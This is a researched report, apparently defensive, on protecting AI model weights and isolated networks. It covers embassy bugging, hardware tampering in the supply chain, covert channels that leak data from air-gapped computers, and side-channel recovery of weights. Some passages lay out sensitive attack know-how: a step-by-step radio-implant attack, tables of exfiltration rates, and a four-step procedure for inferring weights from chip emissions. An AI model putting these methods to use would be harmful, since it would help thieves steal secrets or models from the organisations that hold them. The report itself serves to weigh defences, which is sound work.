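The embassy opened in May 2000, nearly 15 years after work stopped. It cost more than $370 million in total, according to the Air & Space Forces Association. This fits the official records. The State Department had committed about $146 million by March 1987, according to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1987), and Congress later provided another $240 million.

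The State Department originally estimated that the whole complex, including housing, would cost $75 million to $100 million. The final cost was about four to five times that, without adjusting for inflation. Besides the bugs, GAO's *Overseas Construction* (1987) cites poor Soviet materials, design corrections and a contractor that fell behind schedule as reasons for the increase.

Officials spent years arguing over what to do with the unfinished building. The Senate committee wanted to demolish it. In 1990 the State Department estimated that demolishing and rebuilding it would cost $270 million, more than half of it for security (GAO, *U.S. Embassy, Moscow*, 1990). Congress approved a cheaper plan in 1994. Builders took the eight-storey building down to the sixth-floor slab and added four secure floors and a penthouse. The lower floors were for public business and other unclassified work.

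The delay also made the diplomats' work harder. The government spent $35 million renovating the old embassy, which remained crowded and insecure. In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an American arms negotiator recalls that his team held classified meetings in shielded trailers in the new embassy's basement. They wrote secret messages by hand, which a courier took to Helsinki for typing and transmission.

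### Controlling who builds and with what

After these failures, the government paid much more attention to builders and materials. The Senate committee recommended in 1987 that the United States never again let the Soviets make major parts of an embassy off site or supply the construction workers. It also supported a request for $25 million in the next budget year for guards and other protection at building sites. In 1988 the State Department built a facility to inspect and pack office equipment before sending it overseas.

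When the Moscow project resumed, a 1992 agreement with Russia let Americans build the embassy with American materials and control its design, according to the embassy's own history, *About the Embassy*. Contractors needed Top Secret clearances, and armed American guards escorted building materials and furniture from Finland. The rules for SCIFs in the United States similarly provide for cleared observers on site and secure storage for materials.

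Construction began in September 1997, more than five years after the 1992 agreement, and took two years and eight months. Politics and budget disputes caused some of the delay, so the security rules do not account for all of it.

GAO's *State Department* (1991) examined 57 projects in a programme to build more secure diplomatic facilities. More than half were over a year late, and costs had risen by an average of 21 percent. GAO attributed this partly to bad estimates and trouble acquiring sites, so these figures also don't show how much the security rules added.

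The cost of supervision is easier to estimate. If an AI company had 2,000 people building a data centre and paid $150,000 a year for each person who watched them, it would need 600 watchers to match the Soviets' ratio in Washington, costing $90 million a year. To match the American ratio in Moscow, it would need 50 to 100, costing $7.5 million to $15 million a year. The company could use fewer watchers by supervising only the work on the most sensitive rooms, but it would then have to keep the other workers away from those rooms.

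These measures make bugging harder but can't guarantee that a building is free of bugs. Hyde supported rebuilding the embassy with extreme precautions but accepted that a bug might still get in. He argued that a few hidden devices would be far better than a building full of them, and that the Soviets would find it riskier to add more later.

### The recorder at OpenAI

An AI company's ordinary office can be bugged too. On 9 October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. He later pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026.

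Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises the Justice Department's account. Around 30 September, staff found the device plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Its contents were encrypted. OpenAI concluded that someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. Prosecutors say cameras recorded the accused engineer near the room on several dates, although he had no permission to enter it. They also say security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet.

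Officials believe the listening device was meant to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026).

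An air gap around the company's computers would not protect such a conversation, because the words never pass through the network. Executives might discuss how the next model works, when they plan to release it, how they guard the weights, or which experiments failed. A competitor that learned which experiments failed could avoid months of wasted work.

Speech also takes up little space. At 32 kilobits per second, an hour of recorded speech is about 14 megabytes, so a 64-gigabyte memory card can hold more than 4,000 hours. One terabyte of model weights is about 70,000 times as large as that hour of speech. The size of the weights may slow down a thief, but it doesn't protect conversations about them.

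Hyde warned that bugs in the embassy's unclassified areas could help the KGB choose whom to recruit by revealing schedules, personalities and quarrels at work. At an AI company, the same information could help a spy find an unhappy employee with access to the model's weights.

Hyde thought it unrealistic to expect diplomats to save every sensitive remark for a few uncomfortable secure rooms, even when they knew the rest of the building was bugged. A company could hold its most sensitive meetings in a locked, soundproofed room, ban personal devices there and regularly inspect the furniture and screens, but people also talk in corridors, at lunch and at home.

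## Can hardware be tampered with before it reaches an isolated network?

Yes. The US National Security Agency has intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign buyers, installed hidden devices and sent it on. Soviet agents probably did much the same with the GUNMAN typewriters. An altered machine can give an attacker a way into an isolated network and a way out. No public case involves AI model weights, but a company that buys 100,000 AI chips has no reliable way to check them all.

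### Where someone can alter equipment

An engineer designing a chip could add a malicious circuit or weaken the chip's encryption, which would affect every copy. A factory worker could add a component or load altered firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts. A spy agency could intercept a delivery and alter the equipment, a practice known as interdiction. A repair technician could fit an altered spare part.

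Interdiction affects only the target's machines, so other customers can't discover the tampering by accident. But the attacker has to know who ordered the equipment and when it will ship.

Repairs bring new hardware into a large site all the time. If 5 percent of a data centre's 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run AI models) failed each year, about 14 replacements would arrive every day.

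### How the NSA intercepted shipments

*Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an article by an NSA manager in an internal newsletter, describes how the agency tampered with servers and routers being shipped to buyers. With help from other intelligence agencies, the NSA diverted the shipments to a secret location, where staff carefully opened the packages, installed "beacon implants", repacked the equipment and sent it on. The manager called these operations some of the most productive that the NSA's hacking unit ran.

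One set of devices was bound for Syria's state telecommunications company, for use in the country's internet backbone. After several months an implant contacted the NSA, presumably over the internet, since the backbone was connected to it. The NSA used the implant to explore the network and found that the network also carried mobile phone traffic, which let the agency collect records of who called whom and where they were. The case shows that interdiction can get an implant into a well-protected network, but not that the implant could communicate across an air gap.

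The journalist Glenn Greenwald made the newsletter's contents public in May 2014. According to Network Computing's *NSA Allegedly Installs Backdoors On US Network Devices* (2014), he wrote that the NSA repackaged the devices with a factory seal. An intact seal is therefore weak evidence that nobody has opened a box.

*Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (Schneier on Security, 2015) reports that photographs showed NSA staff opening a box from the network equipment maker Cisco, and that Cisco's chief executive complained to President Obama. Cisco's *Customer Recommendations* noted that the newsletter identified no specific Cisco product or implant technique, and advised customers to tighten their network settings and monitor their traffic. Monitoring might catch an implant that uses the customer's network, but not one with its own radio.

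### An implant with its own radio

In December 2013, the German magazine *Der Spiegel* revealed an NSA product catalogue. Vermont Public (2013) reported that it included monitor cables that sent data to NSA agents and USB plugs that communicated by radio.

Schneier on Security's *COTTONMOUTH-I* (2014) reproduces the catalogue entry for one of the USB devices. The device fits a radio and a small computer inside an ordinary-looking USB plug, and one version comes permanently attached to a keyboard. The NSA listed "air-gap bridging" among its functions. Fifty units cost $1,015,000, or $20,300 each. The entry describes what the device "will" do and gives an availability date of January 2009, so it is evidence that the NSA planned the device but not that it used the device successfully.

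An attack with the keyboard version could work like this:

1. The target's own staff take the keyboard into the secure room and plug it in.
2. The implant loads malicious software onto the computer through the USB connection.
3. An operator nearby sends instructions by radio.
4. The software passes files to the implant, which transmits them to the operator.

The keyboard therefore lets the attacker get into the computer, send it instructions and take data out. GoldenJackal's operators had to wait for a USB drive to make each trip, but an operator with a radio link can see the results and correct mistakes immediately, almost as if the computer were online.

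The attacker still needs a receiver within range. The catalogue entry also specifies an old type of USB connection, which limits the speed to 12 megabits per second. One terabyte of model weights would take at least 7.7 days of continuous transmission at that speed, and longer if the radio was slower. A newer device could be much faster.

Radio shielding could block the signal. Thiergart and colleagues would require shielded racks for the machines that process protected models in the Weight Enclaves. An implant inside one of these racks would need another way to send data out, such as a cable that leaves the rack. Shielding would not stop an implant that sabotages training on a preset schedule.

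### Crypto AG and weak encryption

A spy agency can also control the manufacturer. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines around the world. DW reports that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement in 1970 and ran the company together. The Swiss government confirmed in a reply to parliament that American and German intelligence had jointly owned it (Bundesrat, 2021).

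A Swiss parliamentary committee, the GPDel, investigated after journalists exposed the operation. Its report, *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), found that Crypto AG exported "weak" devices whose encryption an intelligence agency could realistically break. An X-ray would probably not have revealed the weakness, because it was in the encryption method and needed no extra component.

This kind of weakness threatens isolated networks that use encryption to link distant sites, because an attacker who taps the line could read the traffic without entering either site.

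Other countries can exploit the same weakness. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a blog post that translates and explains the committee's findings, says Denmark, Sweden, the Netherlands and France worked with Germany to break codes and shared details of the weakened machines. In 1993, Swiss intelligence learned who owned the company, and it later used its knowledge of the weak machines to read foreign messages.

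The committee believed Swiss agencies never received weak machines from Crypto AG, in large part because the agencies could inspect the devices and influence their design. It thought they could do this only with suppliers that developed and built their products in Switzerland. But buying from a domestic supplier does not replace careful inspection, since a second Swiss company sold insecure equipment to the federal government. The Swiss broadcaster SRF identified the company as Omnisec and reported that its customers included Switzerland's own secret services.

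### The disputed Supermicro story

In October 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had hidden spy chips on server motherboards made by the Californian company Supermicro. The magazine claimed that the chips were about the size of a grain of rice and had reached companies including Apple and Amazon.

All three companies denied it. Apple told Congress that it had found no suspicious traffic leaving its network, according to CyberScoop's *DHS, Apple push back on Bloomberg supply chain story*. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements. But *U.S. Agency Backs Tech Firms Denying China Hacked Their Systems*, a Bloomberg report on ITPro Today, cites unnamed national security officials who said the FBI had investigated and that Homeland Security might not have been involved. Apple said it had never been in contact with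 the FBI about such an incident.

An outside firm hired by Supermicro tested a representative sample of the company's motherboards and found no malicious hardware, SecurityWeek reported. A sample could miss chips added only to particular customers' servers. The lack of any physical example is stronger evidence against the story.

Bloomberg said in a second article in February 2021 that its first had described only part of a longer series of events. The NSA responded that it could not confirm the new claims, according to Supermicro (2021). Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, criticised the article's reliance on anonymous and second-hand sources and asked why none of the alleged chips had appeared in public. Bloomberg had not retracted the original story, but without a chip or documents, the story is poor evidence that anyone tampered with these servers.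 The NSA's newsletter is much better evidence that spy agencies alter equipment.

### Trackers and thefts in AI shipments

Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch people smuggling them to China (full story in Maritime Professional, *Uncle Sam is Watching*, 2025). One 2024 shipment of Dell servers with Nvidia chips had large trackers on the boxes, smaller ones in the packaging and others inside the servers. Officials only sometimes tell the manufacturer.

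Dell said it was unaware of any such government programme, and Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the trackers collected data from the servers, but someone who can put a tracker inside an AI server could also put a different device there. China-based resellers told Reuters that they routinely searched for trackers, and another source had seen images of resellers removing some. The searches evidently found some trackers, but the number they missed is unknown.

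Criminals can reach these shipments too. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit*, citing an NBC investigation, reports that thieves had stolen more than $100 million of computing and related equipment in transit since June 2026. Some faked GPS signals, so a tracker showing the right route does not prove the truck followed it.

No government seems to have published a finding of a tampered accelerator, management chip or power system in an AI data centre. The recent warnings come from research. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) describes a report by the security company Eclypsium on the many components that control a running model. These include management processors, which let administrators control a server remotely. An attacker who altered one of these components might, for example, make a coding model favour unsafe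 software.

*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes a way to copy an entire model from the unencrypted traffic between an accelerator and the rest of its server. The attacker needs physical access, which an implant installed before delivery could provide.

### Location checks on AI chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require a way to check where advanced AI chips are. The options include inspections, company statements and signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Inspections would suit an isolated data centre better than signals, because a chip behind an air gap could not send one without a new connection to the outside. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible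 "backdoors" in its chips. Nvidia strongly denies that its chips have any.

### Buying and shipping 50 machines or 100,000 accelerators

A company that needs 50 ordinary computers can send employees to buy them from randomly chosen shops. A spy agency would then have to alter a shop's whole stock or guess which machines the company would choose. For equipment that shops don't sell, Cisco has shipped to decoy addresses so the label doesn't reveal the real customer.

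Anonymous buying does not work for an order of 100,000 accelerators. Only a few companies make them, and an order that large is hard to hide from the manufacturer, the assemblers and the shippers.

Guarding the deliveries is affordable at either scale. With eight accelerators in each server, the order would fill 12,500 servers, or 125 trucks carrying 100 servers each. Two guards per truck for two days, at $1,000 a day each, would cost $500,000, compared with $4 billion for the accelerators at an assumed $40,000 each. But guards protect the hardware only during the journey they accompany, and its parts may pass through several factories before then.

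### Inspecting the hardware

Suppose that X-raying a server and comparing it with one known to be clean takes four hours at $150 an hour. Checking 50 servers would cost $30,000. Checking 12,500 would cost $7.5 million, only about 0.2 percent of the price of the chips, and would keep 27 people busy for a year. Delay could cost more, because holding the whole order back for a week would waste about $19 million if the chips lose all their value over four years.

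An X-ray can reveal an added component but is unlikely to reveal a malicious circuit among the billions inside a chip. Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband added imitation malicious circuits to large chip designs, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them (*Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs*, 2025). The detectors worked from the detailed designs, which a buyer normally lacks.

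*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a paper funded by the US Defense Department, concludes that companies have no practical way to screen incoming chips at the speed modern supply chains require. It proposes checking chips' power use for unusual patterns. The method is for microcontrollers, which are far simpler than AI accelerators.

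Taking hardware apart allows closer inspection but usually destroys it, so a company can dismantle only a sample. If someone had altered 1 percent of the 12,500 servers, dismantling 300 at random would give about a 95 percent chance of including an altered one. It would also destroy $96 million worth of chips, at $320,000 per server. If someone had altered only one server, the chance would be 2.4 percent. One altered server may be enough for a thief, because a server with eight accelerators, each with at least 125 gigabytes of memory, can hold a terabyte of weights.

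### Checking firmware and using two suppliers

Firmware checks scale much better because machines can do them automatically. An accelerator can refuse to run firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature, and can send other machines cryptographic proof of what it is running. The draft SL5 standard would have companies test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, to confirm that these features work. The checks would catch firmware altered during shipping, but not firmware that the maker itself compromised before signing, or a malicious circuit designed to imitate a healthy chip.

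Using two suppliers helps when data has to pass through both products. The draft standard calls for two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, on links between sites. If each supplier independently had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, there would be a 1 percent chance that both were. But one spy agency could have influence over both companies, which would make that chance higher.

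Splitting an order for accelerators between two suppliers could raise the risk of a leak if either product could leak the weights by itself. If each supplier independently had a 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one was compromised would be 19 percent. A second supplier would still help the company keep working if it had to remove the first one's chips.

| Defence | 50 machines | 100,000 accelerators | What it can miss |
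|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous buying | Easy for ordinary computers | Impractical | Changes made to every unit |
| Guarded transport | Affordable | About $500,000 | Changes made before collection |
| X-ray every machine | About $30,000 | About $7.5 million, plus delays | Circuits inside chips |
| Dismantle a sample | A few spare machines | About $96 million for 300 servers | A small number of altered machines |
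| Verify firmware | Automatic if the hardware supports it | Automatic if the hardware supports it | Malicious circuits and compromised makers |
| Two encryption devices in a row | Two devices at each end of a link | Two at each end, but faster ones | Weaknesses in both products |

### Reducing the number of parts to trust

A company can also design its system so that fewer components handle unencrypted weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping weights encrypted until they are inside the accelerator, so a tampered motherboard or network card would receive only scrambled data. The company could then concentrate its most expensive checks on the accelerators.

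Current chips do not fully support this. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators depend on the server's main processor for some of their protection, and that makers of commercial chips do not promise that their products will withstand physical attacks. New security features must be designed into a chip years before it goes on sale. A company that buys 100,000 accelerators may be able to persuade a manufacturer to add them, but a buyer of 50 machines has to choose from existing products.

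## Can data leak from an isolated computer through radio, sound, light or power lines?

Data can leak in these ways, but usually only in small amounts. All computers give off stray signals, and spies have used these to read secrets since at least the 1950s. Malware can also make a computer transmit data, for example by changing the colours on its screen, and researchers have built many such covert channels. No publicly confirmed attack has used one. Most of these channels are far too slow to carry model weights, although the fastest, published in 2026, could in theory send a terabyte in about 11 days.

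### Signals that leak by themselves

Data moves through a computer as rapid changes in voltage. These changes produce radio waves that carry traces of the data, and a cable can act as an antenna for them. Some of the signal also leaves along power lines, and moving parts make sounds that depend on what the computer is doing.

The US military learned about this problem during the Second World War, according to a declassified NSA history that Hackaday's *TEMPEST* (2015) cites. In 1943 Bell Labs was testing a machine that encrypted teleprinter messages. Each time the machine advanced a step, an instrument in a distant part of the laboratory spiked, and the spikes revealed the unencrypted message. The Army doubted that this mattered in practice, so Bell's engineers set up their equipment about 80 feet from a working code room in New York. They recorded for an hour and a few hours later had recovered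 about three-quarters of the text.

Bell suggested shielding the machines, filtering their power and signal lines, and masking the leaks with other signals. But Bell's modified machine was awkward to use, so the Army mainly relied on distance. It told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around each communications centre. That area extended only 50 feet in each direction, and Bell had just read the messages from farther away.

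Britain used similar leaks against foreign embassies in London, according to the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former officer of the security service MI5. In 1956 a hidden microphone picked up the sound of an Egyptian clerk setting a cipher machine each morning, which helped codebreakers work out the settings. From 1960 to 1963 Britain also read French diplomatic messages, because faint traces of the unencrypted text travelled along the embassy's cable with the encrypted version. Wright took part in both operations, and his memoirs are the main public account of them.

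In 1985 Wim van Eck, an engineer at the Dutch telephone company, showed that such spying did not require a government's budget. He reproduced the picture on a computer screen using an ordinary television set and some cheap extra parts, and reported that this could work from hundreds of metres away. More recently, researchers in Uruguay used machine learning to reconstruct the text on a modern screen from the radio noise of its video cable, according to Kaspersky's *A scientific approach to eavesdropping via HDMI*.

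An eavesdropper of this kind gets only what the equipment happens to process. An AI company's screens may show passwords, code and research plans, but they don't display a model's full set of weights, which can number a trillion.

### Signals that malware sends on purpose

Malware can send selected data out of an isolated computer, but it must first get in, for instance on a USB drive. It then transmits the data by varying something that a sensor outside the computer can detect, such as radio emissions, sound, light or power use. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built many of the best-known examples.

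Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) showed in *ODINI* that data can leak through a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Low-frequency magnetic fields pass through the metal, which is why a compass still works inside. Their malware changed the magnetic field around the processor by varying its workload. A sensor 1 to 1.5 metres away could read data at up to 40 bits per second. The malware needed no administrator rights.

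Ordinary office equipment can also send data. *InkFiltration* (de Gortari Briseno, Singh and Srivastava, 2022) demonstrates sending data through the noise of inkjet printers. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025) describes malware that makes a video cable transmit to widely used commercial long-range radio receivers, so the attacker may not need to bring special equipment.

*SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, October 2026) describes malware that sends data by switching USB devices on and off. An attacker could read the signal from the charging indicator of a phone plugged into the computer, from the light on a mouse, or with a radio antenna touching the USB cable. The method was slow and unreliable across devices. For example, a mouse worked on the Windows laptop but a keyboard did not, and none of the five accessories worked on the Linux desktop. The malware also needed administrator rights.

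The table gives the best published laboratory results. Most of the older figures come from comparisons by Choi and colleagues and in *TrojPix* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Medium | System | Best bit rate | Distance | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | BitWhisper, 2015 | 8 bits per hour | 0.4 m | A second computer with heat sensors stands beside the first |
| Printer noise | InkFiltration, 2022 | About 0.5 bit/s | Up to 4 m | Up to 5 percent of bits arrive wrong |
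| Ultrasound | AcousticMesh, 2014 | 20 bit/s | 19.7 m | The computer has speakers |
| Light | CTRL-ALT-LED, 2019 | 3,330 bit/s | 9 m | The receiver has a clear view of the keyboard lights |
| Power line | PowerHammer, 2019 | 1,000 bit/s | Sensor on the wiring | Falls to 10 bit/s at the building's main electrical panel |
| Magnetic field | ODINI, 2018 | 40 bit/s | 1 to 1.5 m | Works through a metal enclosure |
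| Radio from memory chips | BitJabber, 2020 | 300,000 bit/s | 3 m | A radio receiver is nearby |
| Radio from a video cable | TEMPEST-LoRa, 2025 | 21,600 bit/s | Up to 87.5 m | The best rate and best distance are separate results |
| Radio from a video cable | TrojPix, 2026 | 8.1 million bit/s | 20 m | A monitor is connected and on |
| USB power | SPECTER, 2026 | 1 bit/s | Line of sight | The receiver can see the light on a USB mouse |

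These results come from controlled tests, often using equipment the researchers chose. Choi and colleagues, for instance, did not measure how often bits arrived wrong, and the longest radio message they show is 48 bits.

### The fast channel through a monitor cable

TrojPix is 27 times as fast as the next fastest channel in the table. It uses the cable between a computer and its monitor, which carries the colour of every pixel as a stream of electrical pulses. The malware makes tiny changes to some colours, which alter the pulses and make the cable's radio emissions slightly stronger or weaker. A receiver turns these differences back into data.

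The changes are too small to see. Zhang and colleagues asked 50 volunteers to compare a screen before and after the malware started running, and none noticed a difference. The malware, which needs no special permissions, can also show a black screen so that the monitor seems to be off, and stop as soon as someone moves the mouse.

At 20 metres the receiver got about 99 percent of the bits right, and error correction fixed the rest. At 120 metres it got 91 percent right. A concrete wall 30 centimetres thick made almost no difference in a test at 10 metres. The record distance of 208 metres was for a single packet sent outdoors, so it does not show that an attacker could copy large files from that far away.

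The top speed may also be hard to sustain. When Zhang and colleagues sent real files over 10 metres, a 10-megabyte file took 41.6 seconds, a rate of about 2 million bits per second. This is a quarter of the peak rate, which they reached with a receiver that took more samples per second.

### How long a theft would take

Sending one terabyte of model weights (8 × 10¹² bits) would take 63 years at 4,000 bits per second, which is faster than most of these channels. An encryption key is often only 256 bits long, so even a channel running at one bit per second can send it in just over four minutes.

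| Rate | 256-bit key | 50-kilobyte document | 1 terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit/s (SPECTER) | 4.3 minutes | 4.6 days | 254,000 years |
| 40 bit/s (ODINI) | 6.4 seconds | 2.8 hours | 6,300 years |
| 4,000 bit/s | Under 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 63 years |
| 300,000 bit/s (BitJabber) | Under 0.1 seconds | 1.3 seconds | 309 days |
| 2 million bit/s (TrojPix, file test) | Under 0.1 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 46 days |
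| 8.1 million bit/s (TrojPix, peak) | Under 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds | 11 days |

These times are for continuous transmission without errors or redundant data. Based on them, covert channels appear to threaten keys, passwords and short documents much more than whole models. A 50-kilobyte document could describe a model's architecture or explain how to train it.

A stolen key can still expose the weights if an insider has taken an encrypted copy of them out on a drive, and almost any channel in the table could leak a key. A stolen password is less useful, because the thief still has to reach a computer on the isolated network to use it.

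TrojPix weakens the argument that weights are too large to leak this way. But the servers that hold the weights usually have no monitors, so malware would first have to copy the weights to a workstation that has one, and a limit on transfers inside the network could block the copying. The attacker would also need to keep a receiver in range for weeks, and the transmission stops whenever someone uses the workstation.

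### Has anyone used a covert channel in a real attack?

In its 2021 review of toolkits for attacking isolated networks, ESET found no "actual or suspected use of covert physical transmission". It mentioned "alleged sightings" of covert channels in real attacks, but wrote that nobody had publicly analysed and confirmed one. In the best-known claim, which nobody else has confirmed, a security researcher said in 2013 that malware called badBIOS was passing data between his computers by sound.

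No confirmed case appears to have become public since then. GoldenJackal's later attacks and the Ruby Jumper toolkit both used USB drives. In July, SC Media's *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (2026) contrasted TrojPix with real attacks, which often rely on USB drives.

This is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary malware, because isolated computers do not send reports to security companies and a radio signal leaves no entry in a network log. An investigator would probably learn of a covert channel only by finding the malware or the receiver. Still, spies have a reason to prefer USB drives, which are faster than almost all of these channels and do not require a receiver nearby. ESET advises organisations to block the methods that attackers are known to use before spending money on the others. An implant with its own radio, such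 as the NSA's USB plug, is a separate threat because someone has to add hardware to the computer.

### What shielding and distance can do

A well-built metal room blocks most radio channels but is expensive. Shielding only the cable is much less effective. Zhang and colleagues tried wrapping an already shielded video cable in four different materials, and with each one a receiver 20 metres away still got more than 91 percent of the bits right. They recommend video links that do not leak, such as fibre-optic cables. Removing monitors from the most sensitive machines would also stop this channel.

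Distance helps against radio leaks, but a site would need a lot of land to rely on it. Keeping strangers 50 metres away would defeat BitJabber, which worked at three metres, but not TrojPix or TEMPEST-LoRa.

Distance is much more effective against magnetic signals. Guri and colleagues explain that the field weakens with the cube of the distance, so it is an eighth as strong at three metres as at 1.5 metres. An attacker would therefore need to hide a sensor very close to the computer, where guards could look for it. A company that puts its servers in metal enclosures should still keep untrusted equipment and visitors a few metres away.

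The other channels need different barriers. Solid walls stop light, and soundproofing reduces noise. *PIXHELL Attack* (2024) describes malware that makes a screen's electronic parts produce noise that a microphone can pick up two metres away, so removing the speakers is not enough to stop sound. Filters on the power supply, which some SCIFs already have, can weaken signals leaving through the wiring.

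These barriers don't work if the receiver is on the same side of them as the computer. A phone inside a shielded room could record a signal, and its owner could then carry the data out. The ban on phones in SCIFs is therefore also a defence against covert channels.

### Recovering a model from its chips

An AI chip's power use and radio emissions depend slightly on the numbers it is processing, so they contain traces of the model's weights. An attacker could study them without putting any malware on the computer. The usual method works as follows:

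1. The attacker records the chip's emissions many times while it processes inputs that the attacker knows.
2. For one weight, the attacker considers each possible value and calculates how the emissions should change from one input to the next.
3. The value whose predictions best match the recordings is probably the right one.
4. The attacker repeats this for the other weights.

A model's structure is easier to recover than its weights because each type of layer produces a recognisable pattern. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that used these patterns to learn the structure of image-recognition models from a distance. They also made recordings of a language model and could count the tokens it generated.

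Researchers have recovered weights only from very small models or small parts of larger ones. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of this research, describes an attack called BarraCUDA on Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and other devices. The attackers placed a probe near the graphics chip and made about 15 million recordings over ten days.

Horvath and colleagues made the method faster by modelling how the chip handles many calculations at once. They held a probe just above the chip of a newer Jetson computer and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer model. This typically took a few hundred thousand recordings or fewer.

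They also tried a more realistic target, the language model Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion weights. They ran it on an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for home computers. They put an antenna a metre away behind glass, made two million recordings and tried to recover three individual weights. For each one, they assumed the attacker already knew the seven weights before it, which left 5,106 possible values. The correct value ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. This is good evidence that weights affect the signal a metre away, but Horvath and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet use this signal for a practical theft.

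### Why whole models are much harder

*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, November 2026) simulated an attacker who could measure the leak perfectly, with no background noise. The attacker could recover a key for AES, a standard encryption method, from fewer than ten recordings. Copying a simple eight-layer model well enough to match its accuracy took 5,000 recordings, and an 11-layer model took 20,000. Even 200,000 recordings were not enough for ResNet-18, an image-recognition model with about 12 million weights.

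Rounding is part of the difficulty. AI chips store numbers with limited precision, so two different weights can produce exactly the same result, and an attacker can't tell them apart by any measurement. The data also varies less in the deeper layers, which gives the attacker less to compare. In these tests, the number of recordings rose exponentially with the number of layers, while the number of weights made little difference.

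Noise in real measurements makes the attack far harder. With a realistic amount of noise, Qaiss and colleagues needed more than ten million recordings for the first layer alone.

A thief may not need an exact copy. Qaiss and colleagues found that a model with slightly wrong weights can work about as well as the original and takes far fewer recordings to obtain. Horvath and colleagues point out that many companies adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, so a thief who has the public model needs only those. This shortcut does not work against a company that trains its own models from scratch.

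Recovering a frontier model's weights this way would also take an enormous amount of computing. Horvath and colleagues estimate that an attacker who does not know the neighbouring weights might have to test up to 2⁴⁴ combinations, or about 18 trillion, for each weight. For a trillion weights, comparing every combination with 4,000 averaged recordings would take about 7 × 10²⁸ comparisons. Training a similar model would take far less computing. Better methods could reduce the number of comparisons, but the reduction would have to be very large to make the attack practical.

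Metal shielding would stop the leak that Horvath and colleagues measured from a metre away. It is less useful against someone who can open the server and hold a probe over the chip. Preventing that depends on locks, guards and rules against working alone. An attacker with that access would probably have easier options, such as tapping unencrypted traffic between the chip and the rest of the server, or stealing a disk.

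## What does partial isolation protect, and what does it cost?

Partial isolation cuts or narrows some of a system's connections without a full air gap. It protects model weights best, because they are large and slow to move, and does much less for keys, passwords and research ideas. The lighter measures mainly inconvenience staff. The strictest would stop customers from using the protected models and might prevent a company from training one model at several sites. Nguyen (2026) similarly calls isolation "a control objective rather than a fixed condition" in *Air-Gapped*, a sponsored paper from the security training organisation SANS.

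### From lightest to strictest

| Measure | What it mainly stops | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block outgoing connections unless approved | Malware contacting its operators' servers | Data sent through an approved service | Waiting for approval of new destinations |
| Separate administration machines | Theft of administrators' logins through email or web pages | Dishonest administrators | A second computer for each administrator |
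| Hardware-protected computing | A compromised server reading the weights | Physical attacks on the chip | Reliance on features that current chips partly lack |
| Cap on outgoing bandwidth | Copying whole models over the network | Keys, code and documents | Less room for the models' own output |
| Offline storage of idle weights | Network theft of those copies | Theft of a drive and its key | Delay when someone needs a model |
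| Isolated research network with a stricter inner zone | Most remote attacks | Insiders, altered hardware and malicious imports | Slower research and no online customers |

Most office computers can contact almost any address on the internet. Under a default block, a firewall refuses all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses, such as a supplier's update server. Approved services can still carry stolen data, as GoldenJackal showed by sending files out through Google Drive and Outlook. The block costs little to run. Reviewing 20 staff requests for new destinations a day, at 15 minutes each, would take five hours.

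If an administrator reads email and manages servers on the same computer, opening one malicious attachment may give an attacker control of the computer and the servers. A separate administration machine has no email or general web access and connects only to the systems it manages. At $2,500 each, machines for 200 administrators would cost $500,000. They would not have stopped Joshua Schulte, who misused his own access at the CIA.

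Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a control better suited to that problem. An employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically.

### Hiding the weights from the server

Anyone who controls a server can normally read everything in its memory. Hardware-protected computing, usually called confidential computing, is meant to prevent this. Thiergart and colleagues want AI accelerators to work like this in the most sensitive part of the network:

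1. The accelerator uses a key built in at the factory to prove its identity and show which firmware it is running.
2. The sender checks this proof and sends the weights in encrypted form.
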